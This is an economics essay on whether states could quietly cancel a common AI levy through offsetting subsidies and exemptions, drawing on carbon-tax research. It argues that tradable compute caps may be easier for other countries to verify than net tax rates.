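# Fiscal offsetting of a common AI levy and the verifiability of compute caps

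## Taxes, caps and the idea of a common AI levy

A common AI levy would be a tax on artificial-intelligence activity that several states agree to charge at the same rate, with each state collecting and keeping its own revenue. Economists have studied this kind of harmonized tax mostly as a way to set a single global price on carbon emissions. The usual alternative is a cap, an agreed limit on a quantity. For AI, people propose to limit compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, measured in chips, hours of chip use, or arithmetic operations (FLOP).

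Neither an AI levy nor a compute cap exists at the international level. States are negotiating a United Nations tax convention, which covers the taxation of multinationals, wealthy individuals and cross-border business in general. Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, reports that one of its protocols deals with cross-border services, including digital ones. The United States planned to press the other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. At the national level, Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, apparently the first of its kind in the United States, as Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. Predictions of how states would behave under a common AI levy therefore have to draw on proposals, current state subsidies to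 AI companies and research on verifying hardware, while evidence of actual behaviour has to come from carbon and corporate taxes.

### Pricing a harm or limiting it

The case for either instrument starts from external harm, which is a cost that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it and receive no compensation. The economist Arthur Pigou used factory smoke as one of his examples in 1920. The factory pays for its coal and its workers but not for the damage its smoke does to the neighbours, so it produces more smoke than it would if it had to pay for that damage too. Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the harm that one more unit of the activity does. A firm facing the tax can do less of the activity, switch to something less harmful, or raise its prices, so that its customers buy less.

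Under a cap, the government limits the amount of an activity instead of taxing it, and issues permits that each allow one unit. If firms may trade the permits, those that can cut back cheaply sell to those that cannot, and this trading sets the permit price.

*Negotiating Effective Institutions Against Climate Change* (Gollier and Tirole, 2015) adapts an example from other economists that shows how close the two instruments are. The example assumes 100 identical countries in which each person's activities emit ten tons of carbon dioxide. Every ton does $1 of damage in each country, or $100 in all. Eight of the ten tons cost $50 each to avoid, and the other two cost $200 each. Since avoiding a ton prevents $100 of damage, it is worth paying to avoid the first eight but not the last two.

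Suppose every country charges $100 a ton. Emitters cut the eight cheap tons, at $50 each, and pay the charge on the last two because cutting those would cost twice as much. Emissions fall by 80%. If every country instead issues permits for two tons per person, emitters have to cut the other eight, so emissions again fall by 80%, and the permits trade somewhere between $50 and $200. With full information, a government can always find the number of permits that matches a given tax, or the tax that matches a given number of permits.

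Because a tax fixes the price of emissions and a cap fixes the quantity, the two stop giving the same result when a figure is wrong. Suppose the eight tons that seemed cheap to avoid really cost $120 each to avoid. The $100 tax now changes nothing, because paying it is cheaper than cutting emissions. The cap still brings emissions down to two tons per person, but the cuts it forces cost more than the damage they prevent.

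### Why states would want a common rate

In this example, a country that acted alone would be acting against its own narrow interests. It would spend $400 a head to avoid eight tons and spare its own people only $8 a head in damage, while the other $792 of benefit would go abroad. If all 100 countries act together, each still spends $400 a head but avoids $800 a head in damage, so it ends up $400 a head better off. Gollier and Tirole make the general point that a country with 1% of the world's population and average exposure to the damage bears 100% of the cost of its restraint but receives about 1% of the benefit.

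This is the free-rider problem. Each state does best when the others hold back and it does not, and because all of them know this, there is too little restraint. The economist William Nordhaus estimated the shortfall using a simple model in which countries do not cooperate. The average carbon price in the model is the right price multiplied by the sum of the squares of the countries' shares in world output. Ten equal countries would arrive at a tenth of the right price, and Nordhaus concluded that the real world would end up at about that level. Leakage makes the problem worse, because a country that acts alone in taxing its heavy emitters tends to lose production to countries that do not tax theirs, and much of the pollution moves with it.

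A government that raises the price only at home makes a sacrifice for little return. Under a common rate, the higher price would also apply in every other country, so each government would benefit from the others' restraint. In the example, every country would vote for $100. Under a common cap, every country would vote for the 80% cut for the same reason.

Real countries differ, and the differences matter a good deal for AI. Gollier and Tirole also consider a world in which ten of the 100 countries produce all the emissions. The other 90 would vote for a price of $200 and no emissions at all, because the ten would bear the cost. The ten would probably leave the agreement, so keeping them in would require side payments. An AI agreement would start from a similar imbalance, because a handful of firms in very few countries build the most advanced systems. However, those countries are large,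 and a large country keeps more of the benefit of its own restraint. By Gollier and Tirole's reckoning, a country with a fifth of the world's people would keep about a fifth of the benefit, which is too little to produce the right amount of restraint but much more than 1%.

### What an AI levy would be for

All of this applies to harms that cross borders. Most of the AI taxes proposed in 2026 are meant instead to raise money, share out the gains from AI, or soften its effects on workers and on communities near data centres. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists options for American lawmakers, with stated aims that include making companies pay their fair share, discouraging layoffs and checking corporate power. Much of this reflects worry about public finances. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, so the government could lose income just when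 displaced workers need its help. In *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*, Saadoun (2026) makes this argument for governments generally, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both floated proposals that would raise taxes on companies benefiting from AI.

One bill that fits the pattern would tax tokens, the small units of text or other data that a language model reads or produces and that providers bill for. The revenue would go to housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel 2026) lists job loss, energy use and the degrading of media among the harms that a special AI tax might address, but not catastrophe. The academic survey *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka 2026) covers taxes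 on compute, robots and tokens, as well as state-issued compute permits, all as ways to reduce inequality.

A levy to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning loss of human control over AI systems or misuse on a very large scale, for instance to make biological weapons, is a much rarer idea. Faivre and Cen count these risks among the external harms of AI because developers gain from working at the frontier while the danger falls on society at large and on future generations. Carbon emissions pose the same problem, but the risks from AI are much harder to quantify. A Pigouvian tax should equal the harm done by one more unit of the taxed activity, and nobody can say with any confidence how much one more unit of frontier development adds to the probability of disaster.

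In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel mention global security among lawmakers' worries, alongside jobs and the environment, but object that the debate moved on to the choice of tax before anyone had settled what the tax was for.

The purpose of the levy determines who is harmed if a state goes back on the agreement. A government that quietly cancels a tax meant to support its own displaced workers mostly hurts those workers and its own treasury. Other states will object mainly because firms may move their computing to wherever the tax is lowest, so the argument for a common rate is the usual one against tax competition. A government that cancels a levy meant to hold back dangerous development exposes everyone to the danger while keeping the commercial advantage for itself, so only this kind of levy faces the full free-rider problem.

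The purpose of the tax also affects what it should fall on. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP because tokens track displaced work more closely. If a company halves the operations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, a tax on operations falls by half, although the tokens replace as much human work as before. For catastrophic risk, the argument favours taxing nearer the hardware end of the industry. Faivre and Cen hold that a tax should fall close to production when the harm is hard to reverse and arises more from making a product than from using it.

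### Why compute attracts regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the case for controlling compute. AI systems need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it and send it abroad in an afternoon, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power.

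Sastry and colleagues base their argument on four properties of compute. It is detectable because large-scale AI work often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because a government can block access to chips far more easily than access to ideas. It is quantifiable, so it can be measured, reported and verified. Its supply chain is also concentrated. Very few companies control key steps such as chip design, fabrication and making the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a regulator has few companies to monitor.

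In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes that a regulator cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and let developers trade permits, with developers who show better safeguards needing fewer of them. Christoph points out that cloud companies already track use by the chip-hour for billing, whereas judging what a model can do involves a good deal of opinion. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction, describes a more ambitious version. In a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, a group of countries limits the growth of robot and compute production to a factor of four a year and issues permits.

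The comparison with carbon is weak in one respect, as the people who draw it acknowledge. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it and wherever, which is why economists want one price for all of it, but the harm from an hour of chip time depends on its use. It may go into a weather forecast or a dangerous model, and Christoph says that compute is not itself a harm. Sastry and colleagues add that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, that some narrow but dangerous systems need little compute, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. The value of a compute cap therefore depends on how closely the danger is tied to the amount of compute used.

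### What other states would have to check

The parties to a levy or a cap need to know that each state is keeping to it. With a tax, checking the legal rate is not enough. Gollier and Tirole warned that a government could charge the agreed carbon tax and then undo it with compensating payments, presumably opaque enough that other countries would not notice. Economists call this fiscal offsetting or fiscal cushioning. In the example above, a state that charges $100 a ton and hands back $60 for every ton emitted has an effective levy of $40. Cutting emissions costs $50 a ton, so nobody cuts, even though the official rate is still $100.

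AI companies already receive public money and tax relief in many forms, so a government that wanted to refund an AI levy would have many ways to do it. This raises the questions of whether a state can cancel its levy without the other parties seeing it, and whether outsiders can check a quantity of compute more reliably than they can check the net price a company pays after every subsidy and tax break. If the answer to both is yes, even people who would otherwise prefer a tax have a reason to support capping compute.

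## How a government can cancel a tax it has agreed to

Hoel (1993), in *Harmonization of carbon taxes in international climate agreements*, found several practical difficulties with a common carbon tax and thought it unlikely to divide emissions efficiently among countries. Thalmann's *Global environmental taxes* draws on Hoel's papers for one of these difficulties. Almost every country already taxes or subsidizes fossil fuels for other reasons, such as raising revenue or reducing local air pollution. A government that agrees to a carbon tax can offset it by changing those other taxes or subsidies and say that its reasons for them have changed.

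The objection became relevant after the Kyoto conference of December 1997, where rich countries accepted national emissions targets. Cooper (1998), in *Toward a Real Global Warming Treaty*, argued that the targets would fail and that all countries should charge a common carbon tax instead. Cooper granted that somebody would have to watch for other tax or subsidy changes that undermined the tax. Stuart Eizenstat, who had led the American negotiators at Kyoto, objected that governments could neutralize such a tax at home. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener quoted this objection in a 1999 *Yale Law Journal* article, in a section on fiscal cushioning. Thalmann, who takes up Wiener's term, lists offsetting tax cuts and indirect subsidies, such as free land rights, among the hidden means of cushioning.

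In *The Collapse of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), the political scientist David Victor warned that countries could open loopholes for the energy-intensive and exporting firms that a carbon tax would hurt most. He wrote that the result would be a "goulash of prior distortions, new taxes, and political patches", in a passage reproduced by *Compliance*, a web page that defends common carbon pricing. He thought this could damage the economy without making countries pay the full cost of their emissions.

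These warnings conflate two problems that Gollier and Tirole distinguish: lax enforcement, in which the government never collects part of the tax, and undoing, in which it collects the tax and then hands the money back. The difference matters for verification because uncollected tax leaves a gap in the tax accounts, whereas undoing can leave the receipts complete.

### Why a government would sign and then cancel

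Economists call the party that wants a job done the principal and the party that does it the agent. A state that joins a common tax is both. While negotiating, it is a principal that wants every country, itself included, to hold back. Once the agreement is in force, it becomes an agent of the other countries, which rely on it to tax its own companies even though most of the benefit goes abroad.

In the example of 100 identical countries, the common $100 charge leaves each country $400 a head better off. Suppose one country secretly refunds more than half of the charge, so that its emitters stop cutting. Its people no longer bear the $400 cost of those cuts, though they lose the $8 of protection the cuts gave them. They still receive $792 from the other 99 countries' cuts, so their net gain nearly doubles. The country has good reason to keep the refund secret, since the others may stop charging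 the tax if they find out.

Refunding the tax also leaves the treasury no poorer than it was before the agreement, because the revenue stays in the country. Under Hoel's alternative, governments would pay an international agency for every ton their countries emit, and each would choose its own domestic policy. A government could still shield its companies, but it would owe the agency the full amount and would have to find the money elsewhere. Hoel regarded this scheme as very similar to letting governments trade emission permits. Thalmann doubts that rich countries would entrust such large sums to an international body.

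Some motives for offsetting the tax are respectable. Thalmann expects governments to want to protect fragile households and firms, as well as industries that face foreign competition. A minister who eases the tax on a steel town may be thinking about jobs rather than the treaty, but the effect on other countries is the same.

Gollier and Tirole compare the problem with tax collection in Greece during its debt crisis. Greece made very little progress against tax evasion, even though it was under a lending programme and the troika (the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund) was in the country to monitor it. Gollier and Tirole think that a carbon tax could be even harder to enforce from outside. Greece had reasons to collect its taxes, because compliance would end the programme and avert sanctions, and its lenders could cut off the money. Most countries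 in a climate agreement would have no troika, and nearly all the benefit of their compliance would go to foreigners.

The comparison with Greece is better evidence about a government's willingness to collect a tax than about its ability. Greek tax evasion involved large numbers of taxpayers, whereas a government can charge a carbon tax at the border or where the fuel is extracted, as Thalmann points out, so a state that wanted to collect it could do so fairly easily.

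### The channels

Suppose a country has agreed to charge $50 per ton of carbon dioxide. The simplest way to cancel part of the charge is to cut an existing tax on the same good. Burning a litre of petrol emits about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the new tax adds about 11.5 cents a litre. If the government then cuts fuel duty by about 4.6 cents a litre, it cancels $20 of the $50 charge. That cut is small compared with the existing differences in pump prices between countries. Gollier and Tirole cite prices of 2 cents a litre in Venezuela, 97 cents in the United States and 209 cents in Belgium.

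A government can also subsidize the taxed input. UN DESA (2021), the United Nations' economic department, notes in a draft chapter for a carbon tax handbook that fossil-fuel subsidies counteract a carbon tax by lowering the cost to the final user. The subsidy need not appear in the budget, because a state-owned coal company can accept a lower profit and sell to its customers below the market price. Cooper observed in 1998 that some countries still priced coal and oil well below world levels.

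An output subsidy weakens a carbon tax's incentive to produce less, but leaves the incentive to produce more cleanly. If a steelmaker emits two tons of carbon dioxide for each ton of steel, and the government pays it $30 for every ton of steel it sells, the subsidy is worth $15 per ton of carbon dioxide. The company will then make more steel than it would under the tax alone. But if it halves its emissions per ton of steel, it pays half as much tax on the same output and keeps the whole subsidy.

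An exemption removes both incentives for the firms that receive it. Exemptions are common in national carbon taxes. Aldy, Ley and Parry report that the tax Norway introduced in 1991 covered only about two thirds of the economy's emissions. They add that exemptions make a tax more costly overall because they miss cheap emissions cuts in the exempt industries.

Taxing the substitutes is harder to recognize because it leaves the carbon tax and the polluter's bill unchanged. A coal plant emits about one ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, and a gas plant about 0.4 tons. A tax of $50 per ton adds $50 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and $20 to one from gas, so gas gains a $30 advantage. A separate charge of $30 on each megawatt-hour from gas removes that advantage. Electricity still costs more, so people may use less of it, but generators have no new reason to switch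 from coal to gas. Ordinary lobbying can produce something similar. Cooper describes a European energy tax proposal of the 1990s that favoured coal, which several member states mined at high cost, and taxed nuclear power, the lowest-carbon major source of electricity.

Finally, a government can enforce the tax poorly on purpose. Gollier and Tirole argue that authorities would overlook certain polluters or underestimate their emissions even if enforcement cost nothing, because countries gain from free-riding here too. Outsiders would struggle to tell deliberate laxity from incapacity. Thalmann notes that many developing countries already find it hard to make the rate taxpayers actually pay match the rate in the law.

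### What is left of the tax

Most of these channels fit into one formula for the effective levy, the amount a firm really pays on one more unit:

**effective levy = (share collected × nominal rate) − marginal subsidy per unit**

A marginal subsidy is support that grows with each extra unit. If the tax office collects 90% of the $50 tax from the earlier example, $45 remains. The cut in fuel duty is worth $20 a ton and the output subsidy $15, so the effective levy is $10. That is a fifth of what the country promised, although no single measure cancels even half of the tax.

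The $10 is an average, and the effective levy can differ widely between firms. If the missing tenth of the revenue comes from firms that the auditors never visit, those firms pay no carbon tax and still receive $35 a ton in support, so the state is paying them to pollute. The other firms pay $50 and receive $35, so their effective levy is $15. The figure also depends on which decision the firm is making. A steelmaker deciding whether to make another ton of steel counts the output subsidy and faces $10 for each ton of carbon dioxide. When it considers a cleaner furnace, it can ignore that subsidy, which it will get anyway, and it faces $25. The formula leaves out taxes on substitutes, so anyone using it has to look at rival products separately.

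Economists make similar estimates. Bohm and Peterson (2024), in *Fossil fuel subsidy inventories vs net carbon prices*, find large differences in net carbon prices between countries and between industries within a country. They suggest that a national figure could help negotiators compare what each country is doing.

### Why a fixed grant is different

A lump-sum subsidy does not depend on how much the firm uses or emits. A cement company that emits 100,000 tons a year owes $5 million under the $50 tax. If the government refunds $50 for every ton emitted, it cancels the tax. The company could avoid a ton for $30, but it would have no reason to, since it would lose the refund on that ton along with the tax bill. If the government instead promises a fixed $5 million, the company still gains $20 by avoiding that ton, because it spends $30, saves $50 in tax and keeps the full grant.

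In the first year, the treasury takes in $5 million and pays out $5 million under either arrangement. An inspector who subtracts total subsidies from total receipts would conclude in both cases that the country has no carbon tax, which is wrong for the fixed grant. To distinguish the two, the inspector needs to know the terms of the payment as well as its size.

Aldy and colleagues describe a version of the fixed grant built into the tax. The government could charge a firm only on emissions above 15–20% of its historic level. With a threshold of 20%, the cement company would pay nothing on its first 20,000 tons and save $1 million a year, but each further ton would still cost it $50. This works only if the threshold stays fixed. If the government reset it each year to 20% of the previous year's emissions, an extra ton today would save the company $10 in tax next year, which would weaken its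 incentive to cut emissions.

The textbook result assumes that the firm is already in business, can borrow for any profitable project, and bears its own losses. If one of these assumptions fails, a fixed grant can raise emissions too.

A firm may be unable to borrow the money to build a new plant, even if the plant would be profitable after the full tax. If a government grant lets the firm build it, the plant pays $50 on every ton. The government has not refunded the tax, but the country emits more than it would have without the grant.

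Grants also affect whether a firm enters an industry or leaves it. Suppose a plant emits 100,000 tons, has no cheap way of cutting them, and earns $4 million a year before paying $5 million in carbon tax. Its owners would close it. If the government offers them $2 million a year on condition that the plant stays open, they make a profit of $1 million a year and the plant keeps emitting all 100,000 tons. The grant has this effect even though it does not vary with emissions. If the owners could keep the money after closing the plant, they would close it.

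The hardest case is a firm that expects a rescue, which economists call a soft budget constraint. If the owners of a loss-making company believe the state will cover 80% of any loss, they expect a $50 tax on a ton of emissions to cost them only $10. The rescue may look like a lump sum if it comes as a single payment or a purchase of shares, but the company has been expecting more money the more it loses. The problem may be worse for state companies. Thalmann names public and semi-public enterprises among the polluters that may not try to minimize their costs, and a price has little effect on such firms.

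### Compensation or cancellation

An agreement that forbade all relief would probably attract few signatories, so the parties would need a way to tell compensation from offsetting. The most useful test is whether the payment changes what a firm saves by cutting one more ton, subject to the exceptions for entry, scarce capital and rescues. Cooper would let each country spend the revenue as it liked, for instance on lower income or payroll taxes, which returns the money to the public without making emissions cheaper. Gollier and Tirole likewise prefer to help the poor through the income tax within countries and lump-sum transfers between them. They point to farm policy, where governments that support farmers by manipulating prices end up with surpluses.

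A government may have good reasons for wanting a lower rate. Gollier and Tirole give the example of a country that has little ability to tax and redistribute, and wants a low carbon price on cement so that the poorest can afford housing. They have some sympathy for this, but under a common tax the low price would still be a departure from the agreed rate.

The size of the relief is another clue. Aldy and colleagues report estimates that an American permit system could fully compensate fuel suppliers and power generators by giving them 15–20% of its permits for free, because those firms would pass much of the cost on to their customers. A government that returned most of the revenue to the same industries would therefore be giving them more than they lost. However, the estimate applies to a fairly mild policy, and a stricter one would require a larger share.

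All of these tests need a baseline, the level of taxes and subsidies from which the parties measure an offset. Suppose a country already charges fuel duty worth $60 a ton when it signs up to the $50 carbon tax. If the baseline is zero, all energy taxes count towards the $50, so the country already complies and could cut its duty by $10. If the baseline is the level of taxes before the agreement, the country must charge $110 in total, and the same $10 cut would be a breach.

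A common tax can be added to existing taxes or measured from zero, and both baselines have drawbacks. Cooper leaned towards adding a uniform new tax to existing ones, arguing that existing prices reflect national preferences. Gollier and Tirole object that adding a common carbon price to existing ones would punish a country like Sweden, which taxed carbon early and would have to keep a higher price than other countries permanently. But a zero baseline counts taxes that governments levy for other purposes, such as paying for roads or reducing smog and congestion. It would therefore push countries towards the same total tax even though these needs differ between them.

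A government may also have an honest reason to cut its fuel duty when the carbon tax takes effect. The new tax makes people burn less fuel, which reduces local pollution, one of the reasons for the duty. Adding one tax to another also does more harm to the economy. Thalmann therefore considers such a cut quite defensible, but extremely hard to distinguish from an attempt to free-ride. Even a complete record of the country's taxes would not reveal the government's motive.

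### Whether anyone would notice

Defenders of a common tax think other countries could catch most cheating. Nordhaus, replying to Victor in 2005, called the concerns serious but surmountable. Cooper suggested that the IMF, which reviews the finances of nearly all its members every year, could pay special attention to carbon tax revenue. In a later article, quoted in *Compliance*, he added that a government determined to cheat would have to involve many officials in the conspiracy. *Compliance* argues that petrol and wholesale electricity prices are easy to find and show the tax burden on fuel with reasonable accuracy. It adds that the World Trade Organization already polices export subsidies.

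These checks would work best against uncollected tax and large subsidies on fuel itself, and less well against cheap land or a charge on a rival product. A government can also offset the tax openly. A parliament can cut fuel duty, for example, and give the cost of living as its reason. The other countries would know exactly what had happened but would still have to show that it broke the agreement. Nordhaus suggested in 2008 that technical experts could calculate effective taxes under guidelines developed through quasi-legal rulings, much as trade disputes work now. But Thalmann expects enforcement to be extremely difficult and to require governments to let outsiders examine their tax practices in depth.

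## Whether offsetting favours caps over taxes

A government that refunds a tax can raise its country's emissions, but no subsidy can push emissions above a cap that is tight and well enforced. Jonathan Wiener, who discussed fiscal cushioning in a 1999 article, thought caps were less exposed to it than taxes, though he conceded that states may cushion their firms under any instrument. Under a cap, cushioning changes who pays and where the activity takes place, but not total emissions. Economists mainly disagree about whether other countries can enforce a cap more strictly than a tax.

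### What a subsidy does under a cap

Suppose a country emits 100 tons of carbon dioxide a year without regulation. The cheapest ton costs $1 to avoid, the next costs $2, and so on. If the government issues permits for 60 tons, emitters have to avoid the other 40, and the permit price settles at $40, the cost of avoiding the fortieth ton.

The government now pays emitters $20 for every ton they emit. Each emitter is willing to pay up to $20 more for a permit, but there are still only 60 permits, so the price rises to $60 and emissions stay at 60 tons. In general, a subsidy of *s* per unit raises the permit price by *s* and leaves the total unchanged. The money ends up with whoever held the permits at the start, and a government that auctions its permits gets its subsidy back. Under a $40 tax, the same subsidy would cut the effective levy to $20, so emitters would avoid only 20 tons and emissions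 would rise to 80 tons.

This works only if the cap is tight. If the government had issued 110 permits, nobody would have needed to pay for one, and a subsidy could have raised emissions to 110. The European Union based the number of permits in its first trading period, from 2005 to 2007, on what emitters were expected to need, so the cap did little to limit emissions.

National subsidies later helped lower the permit price in that market without changing the number of permits. Gollier and Tirole report that the price fell from a peak of €30 a ton to between €5 and €7, partly because of recession and partly because most member states had introduced large subsidies for renewable energy, which reduced the demand for permits. These subsidies lowered the price instead of raising it because they went to the polluters' competitors. The price became so low that power companies could replace gas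 with coal.

Extra credits did loosen the European cap. The EU reduced the number of permits by 12% for 2008 to 2012 but let companies meet their obligations with credits for emissions cuts in developing countries. Between 2005 and June 2012, 46% of all such credits came from destroying HFC-23, an industrial gas with 11,000 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. This was so profitable that, according to Gollier and Tirole, coolant manufacturers may have built new factories to have more of the gas to destroy. A government that wants to weaken a cap would therefore do better to press for doubtful credits than to pay subsidies. Other countries can count permits, but to judge the value of a credit they have to guess what would have happened without the project.

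### Trading permits across borders

When permits trade internationally, a subsidy can move activity from one country to another. Take two identical countries, A and B, each like the one above, with 60 permits each. Their emitters can trade with each other, and the price is $40. If A alone pays its emitters $20 a ton, the price rises by only $10, to $50, because only half the market receives the subsidy. Emitters in A face a net cost of $30 and emit 70 tons. Emitters in B face the full $50 and emit 50. The total is still 120 tons, but ten tons' worth of activity has moved from B to A.

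A pays for this, because its emitters save $350 by making fewer cuts but must buy ten permits from B for $500, leaving A as a whole $150 worse off. B spends an extra $450 on cuts and receives the $500, so it gains $50. Offsetting would work out much better for A under a common $40 tax. With $20 a ton handed back, its emitters would make 20 fewer tons of cuts and save $600, and A would send no money abroad. Its only loss would be its share of the damage from the extra 20 tons. A cap therefore removes most of the financial motive for offsetting as well as its effect on total emissions.

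A government might still think the $150 worth spending if it wants the factories and jobs at home. Under a compute cap with tradable permits, a state that wanted a larger share of the world's AI capacity could buy it this way without breaking the agreement. If permits could not be traded between states, A would stay at 60 tons whatever it paid its emitters, although the cuts might then cost more overall. Gollier and Tirole see a related risk that very large participants, such as China and the United States, might use their market power to manipulate the permit price. To limit that risk, each should start with roughly as many permits as it will need.

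A cap also gives governments more freedom to help particular groups. A poor country that wants cheap cement for housing can charge cement makers less for carbon without breaking a national limit, as long as it makes up the difference in emissions elsewhere. Gollier and Tirole point out that other countries care only about a country's total emissions.

### What a half-cancelled tax loses

Even without any cheating, a tax and a cap perform differently when nobody knows exactly what cuts will cost. The economist Martin Weitzman set out the standard rule for choosing between them in 1974. It is simplest when costs and benefits follow straight lines. Let *c* be the amount by which the cost of avoiding a ton rises with each further ton, and *b* the amount by which the benefit falls. The government knows both slopes but may misjudge the overall level of costs, and σ² is the variance of that error.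 Then:

**advantage of a tax over a cap = σ²(c − b) / (2c²)**

Weitzman's formula can be derived by supposing that every ton costs θ more to avoid than the government expected. Firms still make the planned cuts under a cap, but under a tax they stop θ/c tons short. Stopping short saves the unexpected cost on those tons, θ × θ/c, but gives up the net benefit they would have brought at the expected cost, ½(b + c)(θ/c)². Subtracting the loss from the saving and averaging over all possible errors gives the formula. The same reasoning applies when costs turn out lower than expected.

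A tax does better when costs rise faster than benefits fall. Many economists say this is true of climate change, because carbon dioxide builds up over decades and one year's emissions hardly alter the harm done by the next ton. A cap does better when damage climbs steeply past some threshold. If the danger from AI rose sharply once systems reached a certain scale, the rule would favour a cap, but nobody has measured how the danger changes with scale.

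*Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the rule to several governments that act strategically and face independent uncertainties. Each should still compare the two slopes, but using only its own costs and benefits. Since most of the benefit of restraint goes abroad, a government's own benefit curve is much flatter than the world's. A state acting alone could therefore prefer a tax even where all states together would do better with a cap.

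Weitzman's original formula assumes that firms really pay the tax. As an illustration, suppose that offsetting leaves only a share φ of it, and that the first ton costs nothing to avoid. Firms then make, on average, only a share φ of the intended reduction, q*, and the advantage of the tax falls by:

**½(b + c)(1 − φ)²q*²**

Suppose the first ton avoided brings a benefit of $30, which falls by $1 with each further ton (b = 1), while the cost starts at zero and rises by $2 a ton (c = 2). Benefit and cost are equal at $20 after ten tons, so q* is 10 and the right tax is $20. If governments cancel half of the tax, the loss is $37.50. Uncertainty about costs gives the tax an advantage of σ²/8 over the cap, where σ is the typical error in the government's estimate of the cost per ton. The tax is therefore better only if σ exceeds about $17, which is nearly as large as the tax itself. The linear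 model is only a rough guide at that point, because with $10 of the tax left, firms would not cut at all if the government had underestimated costs by more than $10 a ton.

Small amounts of offsetting matter far less, because the loss grows with the square of the shortfall. If governments cancelled a tenth of the tax instead of half, the loss would be 1.5, and the tax would be the better choice once σ passed about 3.5. The case for a cap therefore depends on offsetting being substantial, which can't be established just by showing that some money returns to firms.

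Negotiators who expected states to cancel half the tax could also set it at $40 to get an effective rate of $20. This would work if every state cancelled exactly half. But a government that refunds $10 out of $20 may well refund $30 out of $40, which leaves the effective rate at $10, and a state that honoured the agreement would charge twice the intended rate. Montero (1999) extended Weitzman's analysis to incomplete enforcement and found that taxes and quotas designed for perfect compliance are both inefficient in that setting.

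That finding also affects the illustration, which assumes full compliance with the cap. If states also made only half the cuts that a cap required, the cap would lose the same 37.5, and the comparison would return to Weitzman's original formula. The result therefore depends on how much worse enforcement is under the tax than under the cap.

### A formal model and its assumption

*Prices vs. Quantities with fiscal cushioning* (Rohling and Ohndorf, 2012) models this difference formally. Parties can misreport how much they pollute under either a cap or a tax, but a tax has the extra weakness that they can offset it by adjusting their other fiscal policies.

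Rohling and Ohndorf find that the choice then depends on the variance of costs and on how much a ton of reduction is worth (the level of the marginal benefit curve), not just on how quickly that value falls. Under some conditions a cap is strictly better, regardless of the slopes that Weitzman's rule compares.

The illustration above helps explain why the level matters. With full compliance, a tax and a cap aim at the same reduction, so the value of that reduction cancels out of the comparison. When the tax falls short, the benefit of each missing ton is lost. If the first ton were worth $60 instead of $30, the best reduction would double to 20 tons, and losing half the tax would cost $150, four times as much as before. In the extreme case where governments cancelled the tax entirely, the choice would be between a cap and no policy, and a well-chosen cap would win whatever the slopes of the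 curves.

Rohling and Ohndorf conclude from the numerical calculations, which use data from international climate policy, that quantity limits could well be the better choice. This is only a possibility, and it depends heavily on what goes into the model. Their 2010 working paper explicitly assumes that countries enforce quantities more strictly than prices, as does Rohling's conference paper of the same year, *Prices vs. Quantities with incomplete enforcement and different enforcement probabilities*.

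The assumption that caps are enforced more strictly than taxes is reasonable, since fiscal cushioning is an additional way to evade a tax. But because the model assumes this, it cannot be evidence that caps are easier to enforce. If permit fraud or false emissions reports were a worse problem than fiscal cushioning, the same reasoning would count against the cap.

### Counting what a country emits

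The best argument for the premise comes from Gollier and Tirole, who favour an international cap mainly because they think it is easier to monitor. They would hold countries rather than companies responsible for emissions, so outsiders would not need to measure emissions from every chimney. Outsiders could calculate how much fossil carbon a country burned by adding what it extracted and imported, then subtracting what it exported and added to its stocks.

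If a country mines 100 million tons of coal, imports 20 million, exports 30 million and adds 5 million to its stockpiles, it must have burned about 85 million tons. At roughly 2.4 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of coal, it emitted a little over 200 million tons. Its trading partners' records provide an independent check on the import and export figures. An inventory of chips would use similar arithmetic. Any country short of permits at the end of the year would have to buy more.

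Subsidies do not affect this calculation. A coal company may receive cheap land, a bailout or a secret refund, but the same amount of coal still leaves the mine and crosses the border. Inspectors also do not need to know why the government paid the money, a question that makes offsetting so hard to prove under a tax.

The arithmetic has limits, however. A government reports its own mine output and stockpiles, and no trading partner has a matching record of coal that the country mines and burns at home. Fuel records also leave out the carbon that forests and farmland absorb. Gollier and Tirole thought satellites could already observe this absorption, and hoped that satellites would eventually measure national emissions directly. *Compliance* raises the question of whether the case for easy monitoring depends on those satellites, and expresses doubt that they could observe more than large individual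 sources in the near future.

Holding countries responsible also matters because a market among companies is harder to police. Regulators who enforce ordinary pollution rules on small budgets inspect past offenders more often, threaten harsh fines, delay permits for new projects or publicly shame the worst polluters. Calel et al. (2023) argue that the design of carbon markets weakens many of these methods, because trading gives companies the same marginal benefit from breaking the rules. Every company that hides a ton saves the price of one permit, so an inspector cannot concentrate on the firms for which compliance is unusually expensive. A government responsible for its national total still has to deal with this problem at home.

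A carbon price is difficult to monitor even if nobody cheats. Governments restrain emissions through building standards, farming rules and tree planting as well as taxes, and a price agreement that gave credit for these policies would need to convert each into dollars per ton. Gollier and Tirole warn that the conversion may have to differ by country. Planting trees in the far north, for instance, can cover reflective snow and worsen warming. They cite OECD estimates in which the implicit carbon price of electricity-sector policies ranged from below zero to €800 a ton. A cap avoids these conversions because the effect of each policy already appears in the emissions figure.

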